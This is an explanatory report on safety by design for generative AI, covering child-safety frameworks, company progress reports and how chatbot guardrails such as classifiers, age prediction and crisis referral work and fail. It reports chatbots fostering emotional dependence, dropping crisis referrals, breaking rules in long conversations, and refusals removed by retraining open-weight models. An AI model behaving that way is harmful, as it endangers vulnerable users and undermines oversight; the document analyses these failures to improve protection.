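# Safety by design for generative AI and the evidence for its guardrails

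## What does safety by design mean for generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images, audio or video, in response to a request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and image generators such as Midjourney. Other machine-learning systems mostly predict or classify, for example by estimating whether an email is spam or which film a viewer will choose next. *Generative AI*, a position statement from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, uses the same distinction.

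Most of these products use a neural network, a mathematical system with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the network reproduces the statistical patterns in a huge collection of text or images. The trained network is called a model, which a company can build into a product.

An AI product has three stages. Developing covers choosing the data and training the model. Deploying covers release, which means deciding who gets access, through what kind of product and with which settings. Maintaining covers monitoring and repair once people are using the product.

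Safety by design means identifying foreseeable harms and building protections against them into a product, from its initial design through the rest of its life. For example, to prevent an image generator from producing sexual images of children, a company can keep such images out of the training data during development, block requests for them at deployment, and look for users who have bypassed the block during maintenance. If the company skips the first step, the omission is hard to correct later because it can't simply delete a picture from a model that has already been trained on it.

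### From machinery to online services

The core idea of safety by design comes from managing physical hazards. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises employers to rank their options for protecting workers using the five levels in its *Hierarchy of Controls*. The top level is elimination, such as no longer using a toxic chemical. The next two are substitution, such as replacing solvent-based ink with plant-based ink, and engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, which keep the hazard away from the worker. Administrative controls (training, job rotation, rest breaks) and protective equipment rank lowest because they depend on continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. Elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, but they may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage.

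The ranking applies fairly well to chatbots. A company that decides not to offer romantic role-play to teenagers has eliminated a hazard. A filter that blocks sexual replies is closer to an engineering control. Small print under the text box warning that the chatbot can make mistakes ranks near the bottom, because it does nothing unless the user reads and acts on it.

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) required machinery manufacturers to follow a similar ranking. They must reduce risk through design as far as possible, then add protective measures against the remaining risk, and then inform users of any risk still left, "in the order given". They must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". So a warning in the manual is not enough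 if people will predictably ignore it and the manufacturer could have removed the danger through design.

The EU's AI Act applies the same order of design, protection and information to AI systems it classes as high-risk, a category that does not automatically include general chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, an official online text of the Act's risk-management rules, providers must keep managing risk throughout a system's lifecycle and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

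Privacy by design brought this way of thinking to software. The harm it addressed was loss of control over personal information rather than physical injury. Ann Cavoukian, later the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed it in the 1990s. She argued that engineers should build privacy into a system from the start and make it the default setting. Defaults became a central tool because most people never change them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation made a version of the idea law in 2018.

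The online-safety version comes from the eSafety Commissioner, the Australian regulator usually known as eSafety. Its staff began consulting technology companies, charities, parents and young people in 2018. eSafety's *Safety by Design* puts user safety beside privacy and security as a third pillar of product development, and it has three principles:

- Service provider responsibility: the burden of safety should never fall on the user alone.
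- User empowerment and autonomy: people should have tools to manage their own safety, with the most protective settings on by default.
- Transparency and accountability: companies should publish data on abuse and on how well their safety features work.

Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner who launched the initiative, compares it to the seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes that drivers now take for granted. The comparison is useful, but it slightly overstates how well online safeguards can be tested. Engineers can use crash tests and accident statistics to check whether a seat belt saves lives, and the physics of a crash stays the same from year to year. Evidence about a chatbot's safeguards can become outdated as users change their habits and companies replace the underlying model every few months.

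### Why moderation comes too late

Social media platforms have usually responded to harm through moderation, in which a user reports a post and a moderator or automated classifier decides whether to remove it. This suits chatbots poorly because the conversation is private, so no bystander can report it, and the user has already read a harmful reply by the time anyone reviews it. A platform can also remove the copy of a fake sexual image that it hosts, but classmates may have saved their own. In eSafety's *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, a statement from August 2023, Inman Grant warned that relying solely on regulation after the event "could result in a huge game of whack-a-troll".

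An obvious weakness of designing ahead is that somebody has to foresee the harm. *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World* (Howell, 2026) describes eSafety's approach as building protection in beforehand instead of retrofitting it later, and questions whether that is possible when the future is uncertain. The contrast is less stark in eSafety's own account, since its 2024 submission to the Australian government, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, includes "constant monitoring for unanticipated harms following deployment" as part of safety by design. eSafety also doesn't rely on design alone. Its general approach has three parts: prevention, protection, and proactive and systemic change. The approach includes education, research and complaints schemes for people who have already suffered abuse, and safety by design belongs to the proactive part.

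Moderation and reporting tools therefore still have a role. They catch problems the designers missed, and a well-run company uses what it learns from them to design the next version of the product.

### Two meanings of "guardrail"

People in this field use the word "guardrail" in two senses. In the August 2023 statement, Inman Grant urged companies to embed "safety guardrails" into generative AI from the outset, meaning controls in the product. A year later, an Australian Government paper proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI, which were legal duties on the companies that develop and deploy such systems. These duties included managing risks, testing, telling people when they are dealing with AI, and keeping records that outsiders can check.

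The confusion has practical consequences. In December 2025 the government abandoned the ten duties and chose to rely on existing law, with help from a new AI Safety Institute. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called abandoning the duties "a major reversal". A reader who saw only that Australia had dropped its AI guardrails might have thought that chatbots had lost their filters, but no product changed that day. Australia also continued to make law on the subject. In November 2026 Parliament passed a law that could expose technology companies to multibillion-dollar fines for failing to prevent foreseeable online harms, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

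The simplest way to avoid confusion is to reserve "guardrail" for technical or product controls that prevent, limit or detect harmful behaviour by an AI system or its users. A duty in law or binding regulation to assess risks, adopt guardrails or prove that they work is a safety requirement. A company can have guardrails without being legally required to, and can formally meet a safety requirement even if its guardrails barely work.

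### Why generative AI is a hard case

A risk assessment under the machinery directive starts by defining the machine's limits, which include its intended use and foreseeable misuse. A band saw has few uses, but a general chatbot replies to almost anything a person can type, in dozens of languages, and each reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Testers can therefore try only a sample of the possible conversations, because there are too many to list.

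Responsibility is also spread across companies, because the same model can power many products, such as a homework helper, a customer service desk and a companion chatbot (one designed or used for continuing personal or emotional conversation). The developer that trained the model may know little about who uses each product. The company that built the homework helper knows its users better, but it did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect it.

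A chatbot's safety also depends on chance. It builds its reply piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a set of likely continuations, so the same question can get a safe answer one day and a harmful one the next. Small failure rates add up over many messages. Suppose a chatbot mishandles one sensitive message in a thousand, and a user sends ten such messages a week for a year, or 520 in all. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.999^520, or about 41%. Real failures are probably not independent, since one bad reply stays in the conversation and can influence the next. At the same failure rate, a service that receives a million such messages a day would produce about a thousand bad replies a day. The AI Act makes some allowance for chance. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds"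 chosen in advance, so a provider has to decide how much failure is tolerable.

Finally, developers cannot recall some models. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the model overnight for every user. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, outside the developer's control. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the old copies will still work, and the developer cannot carry out the maintenance stage on them. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, whereas the CDC says the best engineering controls prevent users from modifying or interfering with them. Decisions made before release therefore matter far more for open-weight models, above all decisions about what to include in the training data.

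### A 15-year-old and a chatbot

A 15-year-old might start using a general chatbot for homework. It explains quadratic equations patiently and at any hour. After a few weeks, the student mentions a falling-out with friends, and the replies are kind. By the end of term, most of the conversations are about loneliness, sleep and arguments at home, and some take place at two in the morning.

The student's behaviour is the sort of "readily predictable human behaviour" that the machinery directive requires manufacturers to plan for, even if the company marketed the product for study and work and its terms of use say that it is no substitute for a counsellor. Australian legislators have reached a similar view of one of the risks. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* describes an amendment that would still let children use chatbots, but would require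 services to shield them from those that imitate emotional closeness and lead a child to rely on them instead of on other people.

Several harms are foreseeable here, and different people can prevent them. In the table, the developer trains the model and the product company runs the chatbot. They are often the same firm.

| Foreseeable harm | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers, or finished essays that replace learning | The developer, by improving accuracy; the product company, by offering a study mode; teachers, through the work they set |
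| Replies that worsen a crisis, such as details of self-harm methods | The developer, by training the model to answer safely; the product company, by spotting signs of crisis and pointing to human help |
| Sexual or romantic conversation | The developer, through training; the product company, by switching it off for under-18s, if it knows the user's age |
| Emotional dependence | The product company, which chooses the chatbot's persona, memory and notifications; parents, if they notice |
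| Exposure of private confidences | The product company, through default settings and short storage times |
| Fake sexual images of a classmate | The developer, through the choice of training data; the product company, by blocking requests; app stores, by refusing "nudify" apps |

The last row is relevant to the homework story because many chatbots also generate images, and the student could be the culprit or the victim. In August 2023, eSafety received its first reports of students using generative AI to make sexually explicit content to bully other students.

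The right-hand column lists the product company in every row and never lists the 15-year-old. Teenagers should have easy ways to close the app or report a bad reply, but a plan that depends on a distressed child making good decisions is at the bottom of the CDC's ranking. The company's choices also interact, and a crude one can do harm. A filter that blocks every mention of suicide will also block an essay on *Hamlet*, and may cut the student off just as they begin to ask for help.

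### Three questions inside "does it work?"

Suppose the product company adds a guardrail that detects messages about self-harm and responds with a crisis line and a gentler reply. Whether it works could mean any of three things, and a good answer to one can hide a bad answer to another.

**Does the control function?** A self-harm detector functions if it flags messages about self-harm and doesn't flag an essay on *Hamlet*. The company can test the software before release with a set of sample messages. Most of the testing that the AI Act requires is of this kind, because it is meant to show that a system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements.

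**Does exposure to harm fall?** A detector can pass every test while the student sees as many dangerous replies as before. The student may write in slang that the test messages did not include, or may dislike the new tone and move to a companion app with no detector. The CDC advises employers to check regularly whether their controls are reducing workers' exposures, so confirming that a ventilation fan runs is not enough.

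**Does harm fall?** The ultimate aim is for fewer young people to hurt themselves, become isolated or suffer abuse. eSafety has this in mind when it says that companies should share innovations that improve "safety outcomes for users". Lower exposure may reduce harm, but it might not if the guardrail removed replies that upset the student without much affecting what they did next. Serious injuries are also rare and have many causes, and the company may never hear about them, so its own records will seldom be enough to show whether harm has fallen.

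## What do the main frameworks ask developers to do?

One of the most detailed frameworks, *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, covers only the sexual abuse of children. Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology to find abuse imagery online, published it in April 2024 with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that promotes responsible technology. The framework contains nine principles, three for each stage of a product's life, and recommends 23 measures for putting them into practice. Seven companies helped write it, including Amazon's cloud AI division, the image-model developer Stability AI, and two sites that host other people's models, Civitai and Hugging Face.

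The main target is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, meaning sexual imagery of children made or altered with generative AI. Some offenders produce new images of children who have already suffered abuse, and others turn ordinary photographs of children into sexual images. According to Thorn, even images of fictional children do harm, partly because investigators looking for a real child in danger have to sort through them.

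For each measure, Thorn states which kinds of company should adopt it, how much coordination it needs and how much difference it should make. It rates 16 of the 23 as "significant", which it defines as "a game-changing intervention", and the other seven as "incremental". These ratings are estimates. Thorn briefly explains how each measure should help but gives no measured effects.

### Development

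The first two measures concern training data. Developers should avoid sources known to contain abuse material, scan whatever else they collect, and remove and report anything they find. Even if the training data contains no abuse material, a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may still be able to produce sexual images of children, because image models can combine things they learned separately. Thorn therefore asks developers of open models not to include both in the same training data. This measure doesn't apply to closed models, presumably because their owners can still filter requests and outputs.

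Developers should also red team their systems, which means having testers deliberately try to make them behave harmfully. Thorn wants this done throughout development, with retraining whenever a test finds a fault. Producing child sexual abuse imagery may be a crime even in a test, so Thorn suggests checking separately whether the model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can depict children realistically. A model that does both well and is good at combining concepts can probably produce the illegal imagery too.

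The other three development measures are marking images and videos so that investigators can tell they are synthetic, writing down what training data the company allows, and forbidding customers to use the model for abuse. Thorn adds that companies should not offer a service in any language where they cannot protect users, which would be a demanding rule for a general chatbot.

### Deployment

A company that runs a model on its own servers should scan requests and outputs for abuse, give users a way to report problems, and act against people who break the rules. It should also show a warning to anyone who seems to be looking for abuse material, release new products to small groups first, and describe its child-safety work in the model's documentation.

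Three of the seven deployment measures (scanning, enforcement and warnings) apply only to closed models. For open-weight models, which are outside their developers' control, much of the work falls to the sites that host them. Thorn asks those sites to assess each image model before offering it and to sort it into one of four groups:

- The model cannot generate child sexual abuse material.
- It can do so when a user explicitly asks.
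- It sometimes does so when nobody has asked.
- Someone has optimised it for that purpose.

Sites should never host a model in the last group. They should hold back models in the middle two groups until the developer has added protections. If that is impractical, the site can run the model on its own servers, where it can filter requests and prevent downloads.

A site that cannot test every uploaded model may rely on developers' answers about training data, filters and testing. This fallback is weak because developers who would upload a dangerous model are the least likely to describe it honestly.

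### Maintenance

Much of Thorn's advice for the period after release is about other people's products. Thorn says search engines should remove links to "nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Hosting sites should find and delete known abuse models by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, and should assess models they accepted before testing began. Companies should also monitor how offenders get around their protections and check that old safeguards still work on each new model.

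One measure is for companies to tick the field that marks a file as AI-generated when they report such an image to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Thorn rates this as significant because analysts need to know whether they might be looking at a real child.

Thorn lists independent audits and public transparency reports as "further opportunities", separate from the 23 measures. This category is for ideas that need more research or coordination, or that smaller organisations cannot yet afford.

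### Drawbacks and omissions

Thorn lists several ways its own advice could backfire. Removing too much from the training data could make a model worse at harmless tasks. Automated detectors make mistakes, so people should review important decisions and users should be able to appeal. A detector may also be biased, for example by finding abuse images of light-skinned children more reliably than those of dark-skinned children. Reviewers and red teamers may suffer lasting trauma from what they see, so Thorn asks companies to provide training and psychological support.

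This list omits privacy, although Thorn suggests that companies consider identity checks for high-risk uses. Thorn acknowledges that its resources and its view of regulation lean towards the Global North, and that it leaves out app stores, domain registrars and companies that rent out computing power. Leaving out app stores matters for the homework story, because a student who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may well start there.

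### How early should guardrails come?

The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), written with IBM Consulting, is broader and less specific. It covers generative AI models in general and risks that include false statements, misuse and harmful output. It divides people into model creators, model adapters, those who use a model directly and those who use an application built on one. In the earlier homework helper example, the developer of the underlying model is the creator, the company that turned it into a study tool is the adapter, and the student is an application user.

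Its central recommendation is to "shift left", a software engineering phrase for moving tests and protections earlier in development. Creators should add guardrails while building a model instead of waiting until release. At release, they should set rules for its use and document its limits for the companies that will adapt it. Those companies should then add protections for their particular use before connecting the model to an application.

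The argument is mostly about cost. If someone uses a legal right to have their personal information deleted after a model has learned it, the model's creator may have to retrain the model, and everyone who has adapted the model struggles to keep the information out of its replies.

The World Economic Forum asks developers to weigh how well a guardrail works at a given stage, what it costs and how much it limits the model's creativity. It does not claim that earlier is always better, and it acknowledges that red teaming may miss unknown risks, especially before mass release. Thorn also does not rate earlier measures consistently higher. Seven of its nine maintenance measures count as significant, compared with five of seven in development and four of seven in deployment. Keeping abuse material out of one developer's training data does not fix models that less careful developers have already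 released.

The World Economic Forum also uses "guardrail" broadly enough to include documentation, licences and staff procedures.

The position statement from eSafety, the Australian regulator, came before both, in August 2023. It recommended red teaming before deployment and regular stress tests by diverse teams, much as Thorn did later. But more of its list concerns how a company treats its users and deals with outsiders. eSafety asked for properly resourced trust and safety teams, informed consent to data collection and use, real-time support for users, and clear routes for passing cases to police or support services. It also asked for age-appropriate design backed by age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. It listed third-party audits among the steps companies could take immediately, while Thorn left them for later.

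Presidio helps developers settle which company is responsible for what, and eSafety's list shows what a safety department should be able to do. Of the three documents, only Thorn's is specific enough for an engineer to turn into a list of tasks, because it covers so few harms.

### Frameworks for children and schools

The 15-year-old with the homework chatbot also faces risks other than child sexual abuse. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025), now in its third version, is based on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and is written for governments and companies. Its ten requirements include safety, privacy, fairness, transparency, inclusion, children's best interests and well-being, and preparing children with the skills they need.

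UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* criticizes approaches that stop at preventing harm. It calls safety "the minimum requirement, not the goal", and argues that content filters, age checks and parental controls are necessary but treat children as an afterthought if companies do nothing else. The criticism would apply to much of Thorn's framework, though Thorn did not set out to cover children's wider interests. UNICEF's broader aim is also harder to test, because a company can count the abuse images its filter missed, but it is less clear how to measure whether a chatbot supports a child's dignity.

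Involving children in design is another difficulty. In UNICEF's *From principles to practice*, participants agreed that children's views matter but were unsure whether children should take part in testing and what safeguards they would need. Some wondered whether consulting caregivers or using synthetic data would be safer. The document also favours minimum protections even in products not intended only for children, because families share devices and many products have both adult and child users.

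The UK Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI, first published in January 2025 as "expectations", apply to tools used in schools and colleges. They cover filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, testing and governance. For example, a filter should keep working throughout a long conversation, and the product should alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful content. A 2026 revision added standards on manipulation, mental health, and children's emotional and cognitive development. The supplier that deals with the school must ensure its product meets the standards, even if another company built the model. This is a practical way to handle divided responsibility, because a school can question its supplier much more easily than it can question the model's developer.

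The 5Rights Foundation, a British children's rights charity, published its *Children & AI Design Code* in 2025. The code asks developers to identify, assess and reduce risks to children at each stage of an AI system's life. It covers AI in general, including systems that recommend videos, and applies to products that children are likely to use even if the company designed them for adults.

| Framework | Harms | Who should act | Status | Reporting |
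|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn and All Tech Is Human, 2024 | Child sexual abuse and exploitation | Developers, model hosts, data hosts, social platforms, search engines | Voluntary | Illegal material to the authorities where the law requires it; signatories separately promise progress reports |
| eSafety, 2023 | Online harms, including child abuse material and deepfakes | The technology industry | Advice from a regulator | Recommends evaluation and outside audits |
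| World Economic Forum and IBM Consulting, 2024 | General risks of generative AI | Model creators and adapters, with some attention to users | Voluntary | No duty; recommends documentation for other companies |
| UNICEF, 2025 | Risks to children's rights and well-being | Governments and companies | Guidance | Calls for transparency and accountability |
| UK Department for Education, from 2025 | Harms to pupils, including exposure to harmful content | Suppliers to schools and colleges | Standards that schools can apply when choosing products | Alerts and usage reports to school staff |
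| 5Rights Foundation, 2025 | Risks to children from AI systems | Organisations that build or deploy AI | Voluntary | No duty to an outside body |

None of these documents is itself a law, although some of what they recommend overlaps with legal duties.

### What the signatories have reported

Thorn's framework is unusual because there is a public record of what companies did with it. Eleven companies have made commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They could commit to the principles alone or to the detailed measures as well. Hugging Face helped write the framework but is not on the list, a notable absence given how many open models it hosts.

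Reporting began with the smaller companies. In July 2024, Thorn (2025) published updates on Civitai and on Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios. Invoke, an image-generation service, joined them in October. That month, Civitai and Metaphysic both reported no additional progress, and Metaphysic said it was in the middle of raising money. Metaphysic again had nothing new to report in January 2025. Thorn then moved to annual reports for companies "who choose to participate".

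The first of these, Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), covers April 2024 to April 2025. All eleven companies appear in it, so none had dropped out entirely. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI only supplied links to their own transparency reports. The other eight answered Thorn's survey, but two of them, Meta and OpenAI, described their safeguards without giving any figures on results.

Civitai gave the most numbers. It reported detecting 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on child sexual exploitation and displaying about 1.7 million warnings. It removed 258 models optimised to produce abuse material and blocked 380 attempts to upload such models. It also banned 21,842 accounts for various violations. Invoke detected 3,302 prompts and reported all of them to NCMEC.

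Anthropic found 859 instances of abuse material in users' uploads and reported them all. It said it had tested every model it deployed for child-safety risks. Google used more than 19,000 adversarial prompts to test its systems and evaluated over 700,000 replies in 2024. It did not say how many of the replies were unsafe, so the figure doesn't show how well its models performed.

For other commitments, companies provide only descriptions of their practices. OpenAI says it scans uploads and outputs, that a person reviews every flagged image and video, and that it blocks known abuse sites from ChatGPT's search results. Meta says it filters its training data and checks replies from its hosted models before users see them. These accounts are fairly detailed and may well be accurate, but they give readers no way to judge how often the systems fail.

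In its October 2025 summary, Thorn counts hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of removed models over the year, and concludes that safety by design "is effective" when companies implement it with care. But about 99% of the blocked prompts counted in the survey answers, and all of the removed models, come from Civitai, a site with a serious problem that did a lot of moderation. The totals provide little evidence about whether offenders now find it harder to make abuse images, since a person blocked on one site can download a model and use it at home.

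### What self-reporting can establish

Thorn says it did not audit or confirm what the companies told it. It also supplies detection software to some of them, including OpenAI, so it is not fully independent.

Even so, the reports are useful because they give regulators, journalists and researchers specific public statements to check. They can also show change over time. In July 2024, Thorn noted that Civitai was not checking what its image generators produced, and by January 2025 Civitai had introduced automated checks.

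The admissions are the most believable parts, because a company has little reason to invent failures. After a year, Civitai was still not assessing new models before hosting them, although this is one of the framework's main demands for hosting sites. It had applied its technical fix to only one series of models, based on an older open-weight image generator. According to Thorn, that generator was the most popular base model on dark-web forums devoted to child abuse as of November 2024. Mistral had not yet started checking its hosted models' outputs for child exploitation, and Invoke was not scanning uploaded images for known abuse material.

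Counts of detected abuse are much harder to interpret. Invoke had reported 73 prompts by October 2024 and 2,822 by January 2025. In between, it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own. The new tool may have caught attempts that the old one missed, or it may have raised more false alarms, since Invoke says its system leans towards flagging too much. More people may also have tried to abuse the service.

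Reports of zero detections are just as ambiguous. Metaphysic found no abuse material, which is plausible because it uses footage from film studios and lets nobody outside the company use its models. Mistral also detected none in what users sent to its hosted models, but it had stopped using Thorn's tool for recognising known images and declined to publish the accuracy of its own detectors.

A figure of 100% can also mislead. Mistral said it had audited 100% of its training data, but it was referring to a general filter for sexual content, which Thorn warns can miss signs specific to child abuse. Civitai attaches information about origin to 100% of the images and videos generated on its site, but Thorn still counts the commitment as unfinished because users can remove that information.

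Civitai puts the accuracy of its output detectors at 75% to 80%, but accuracy alone doesn't show how well they catch abusive images. If only one image in a hundred were abusive, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. It would be more useful for Civitai to report what share of abusive images its detectors catch and what share of their alarms are false.

Thorn published its own lists of unfinished work for only four companies: Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral. Participation in that analysis was voluntary. There is no such list for Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, but that doesn't show whether they had met all their commitments. A ranking based on the published gaps would therefore penalize the companies that were most open about them.

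Thorn sees technical standards as a route to outside auditing. In September 2025, a working group it helped establish at the IEEE, an engineering standards body, voted to send a draft standard on child protection across the AI lifecycle to ballot. An auditor using a shared standard could ask every company for the same measurements and, where the law allows, test the systems directly.

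## How do the guardrails work, and what are the limits of each?

Suppose the 15-year-old from the homework example writes to the chatbot, "I could disappear and nobody would notice." The message might be a passing complaint or a sign of suicidal thinking. Companies have eight main kinds of control for handling such messages. Some shaped the model months earlier, some run in the seconds before the reply appears, and some bring in other people afterwards. OpenAI has published how most of them work in ChatGPT.

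### Controls that shape the reply

The earliest control is training-data filtering. If the developer has removed pages describing methods of self-harm, the model has less detail to give when a conversation turns to them. Filtering does not make the model's replies any kinder, though, and it is hard to do precisely. A narrow filter leaves harmful pages in, while a broad one would also remove clinical advice and accounts by people who recovered, which could help the model respond well.

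Developers then train the model to refuse some requests and redirect others. Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and reply with empathy, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A newer method, "safe completions", trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, so it may give a partial answer instead of refusing outright. But training doesn't guarantee these responses, and its effect can fade over a long conversation, which is worrying for a student who has been confiding in the chatbot all term. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at the first mention of suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

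System instructions are text that the product company adds to every conversation, usually hidden from the user. They can set a persona, rule out a topic or state that the users are schoolchildren. A company can change them in minutes, but the model doesn't always follow them, and some make the product less safe. For example, an instruction to act as a devoted friend may encourage the emotional dependence that other controls are meant to prevent.

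Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whole products for this reason in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They ran 960 conversations between eight product configurations and simulated users in crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. Three of the configurations were Character.AI personas ("Best Friend", "Therapist" and "Bully Cheerleader") built on the same default model. A language model flagged harmful behaviour, such as validating hopeless beliefs or drawing the user away from other people. Companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation and general chatbots averaged 5.0, though Grok 4.3, a general chatbot, averaged 12.0. Product design probably explains part of the gap between the two groups, but the companion apps also run on different models.

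### Checks on the message and the user

A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories. An input classifier checks the student's message before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the reply before the student sees it. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that sorts messages and replies into categories defined by whoever installs it. Dong and colleagues note that its reliability is not guaranteed, because it depends on how well the underlying model interprets those categories. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails converts a message into numbers that represent its meaning, finds the most similar stored examples, and follows the dialogue rules attached to them.

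Classifiers block some harmless text and miss some harmful text. One may block the *Hamlet* essay and pass "I could disappear", which contains no word for death or injury. OpenAI found that when ChatGPT failed to block something it should have, the classifier had usually rated the content as less serious than it was.

More context can help. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If the student had mentioned self-harm last week, the system could treat tonight's message as more urgent. In tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rate of safe responses rose by 50%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so it could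 have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

Age assurance determines which rules apply to a user. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals including the account's age, the usual hours of activity and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that uncertain cases get the teenage settings. These settings reduce content such as romantic role-play and depictions of self-harm. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can appeal with a selfie or an identity document, but this means giving up some privacy. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the outside firm that checks the selfie or document deletes it within seven days.

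The more dangerous error is classifying a minor as an adult. The Decoder, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, put the rate at roughly 12% of minors. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week would lack the teenage protections. OpenAI has kept adjusting the system, so the rate may have changed.

### Bringing in other people

If someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT is trained to direct them to professional help, such as the 988 line in the US or Samaritans in the UK. They may well decline. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. All the chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in their first reply. The scripted user then declined up to ten times. Eight chatbots dropped the recommendation after the first refusal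 in at least half of their conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 continued recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through an average of 9.94.

A chatbot's persistence alone is a poor measure of care. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about the user's safety once the subject had changed, while the Claude models asked in nearly every reply after a refusal. Only 2% of replies urging outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They tested the models without system instructions, so consumer apps may behave differently.

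If a student has linked accounts with a parent and ChatGPT detects possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and contacts the parent if it finds signs of acute distress. In its announcement of parental controls, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms but argues that silence would be worse. Adults can nominate a friend or relative to receive similar alerts. OpenAI aims to complete the reviews for these adult alerts in under an hour (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026), which is quick for a human team but could be slow in an emergency.

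Common Sense Media, a US children's media charity, tested ChatGPT's parental alerts in 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts and received no alerts about these conversations. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The missing alerts alone don't show which step failed. The detector may have missed the messages, the reviewers may have decided against an alert, or the accounts may not have linked properly. Chatterjee's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that the chatbot also talked to teenagers like a friend.

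Monitoring after release comes too late to change a reply already sent, but it can improve the next version. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards after ChatGPT was retrained with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The main weakness of monitoring is that companies tend to study the conversations their detectors flag, so they can overlook the ones the detectors miss. Updates can also undo earlier gains. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues compared two versions of a chatbot, the newer one dropped the referral sooner.

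### What survives in an open-weight model?

Most of these controls belong to the service around the model, so they disappear when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere.

| Control | Who controls it | What remains in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Developer | The gap in knowledge, unless someone trains the material back in |
| Training to refuse or redirect | Developer | All of it at first, but retraining can weaken or remove it |
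| System instructions | Product company | Nothing; the new operator writes its own |
| Input and output classifiers | Whoever hosts the model | Nothing, unless the new operator installs some |
| Age assurance | Product company, often with a verification firm | Nothing |
| Crisis referral | Developer for the trained reply; product company for local numbers and buttons | The trained reply, until retraining changes it |
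| Human review | Product company | Nothing |
| Monitoring after release | Product company and developer | Nothing, apart from faults that outsiders report |

Filtering training data is the most durable of these guardrails. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without certain hazardous biology material withstood extensive retraining, whereas even harmless retraining weakened some other safeguards. However, filtering works best against specific dangerous knowledge, and emotional dependence doesn't come from any particular set of facts that a developer could leave out.

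### Why adding layers may not help much

No control is dependable enough on its own, so companies use several and hope one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares it to nuclear safety, where emergency plans back up a reliable plant.

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful outputs get past both. If they miss the same outputs, 10% still get through. Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between. A formula in *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) gives a combined miss rate of 1% plus 9% times the correlation between the filters' errors, which is 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

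Eslamimehr also shows why a third or fourth filter may add little. Suppose no filter can recognise 2% of harmful outputs, and each filter independently misses 10% of the rest. Two filters together miss 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. A third lowers this to 2.1%, but no number of similar filters can lower it below 2%. Each extra filter can also add false alarms.

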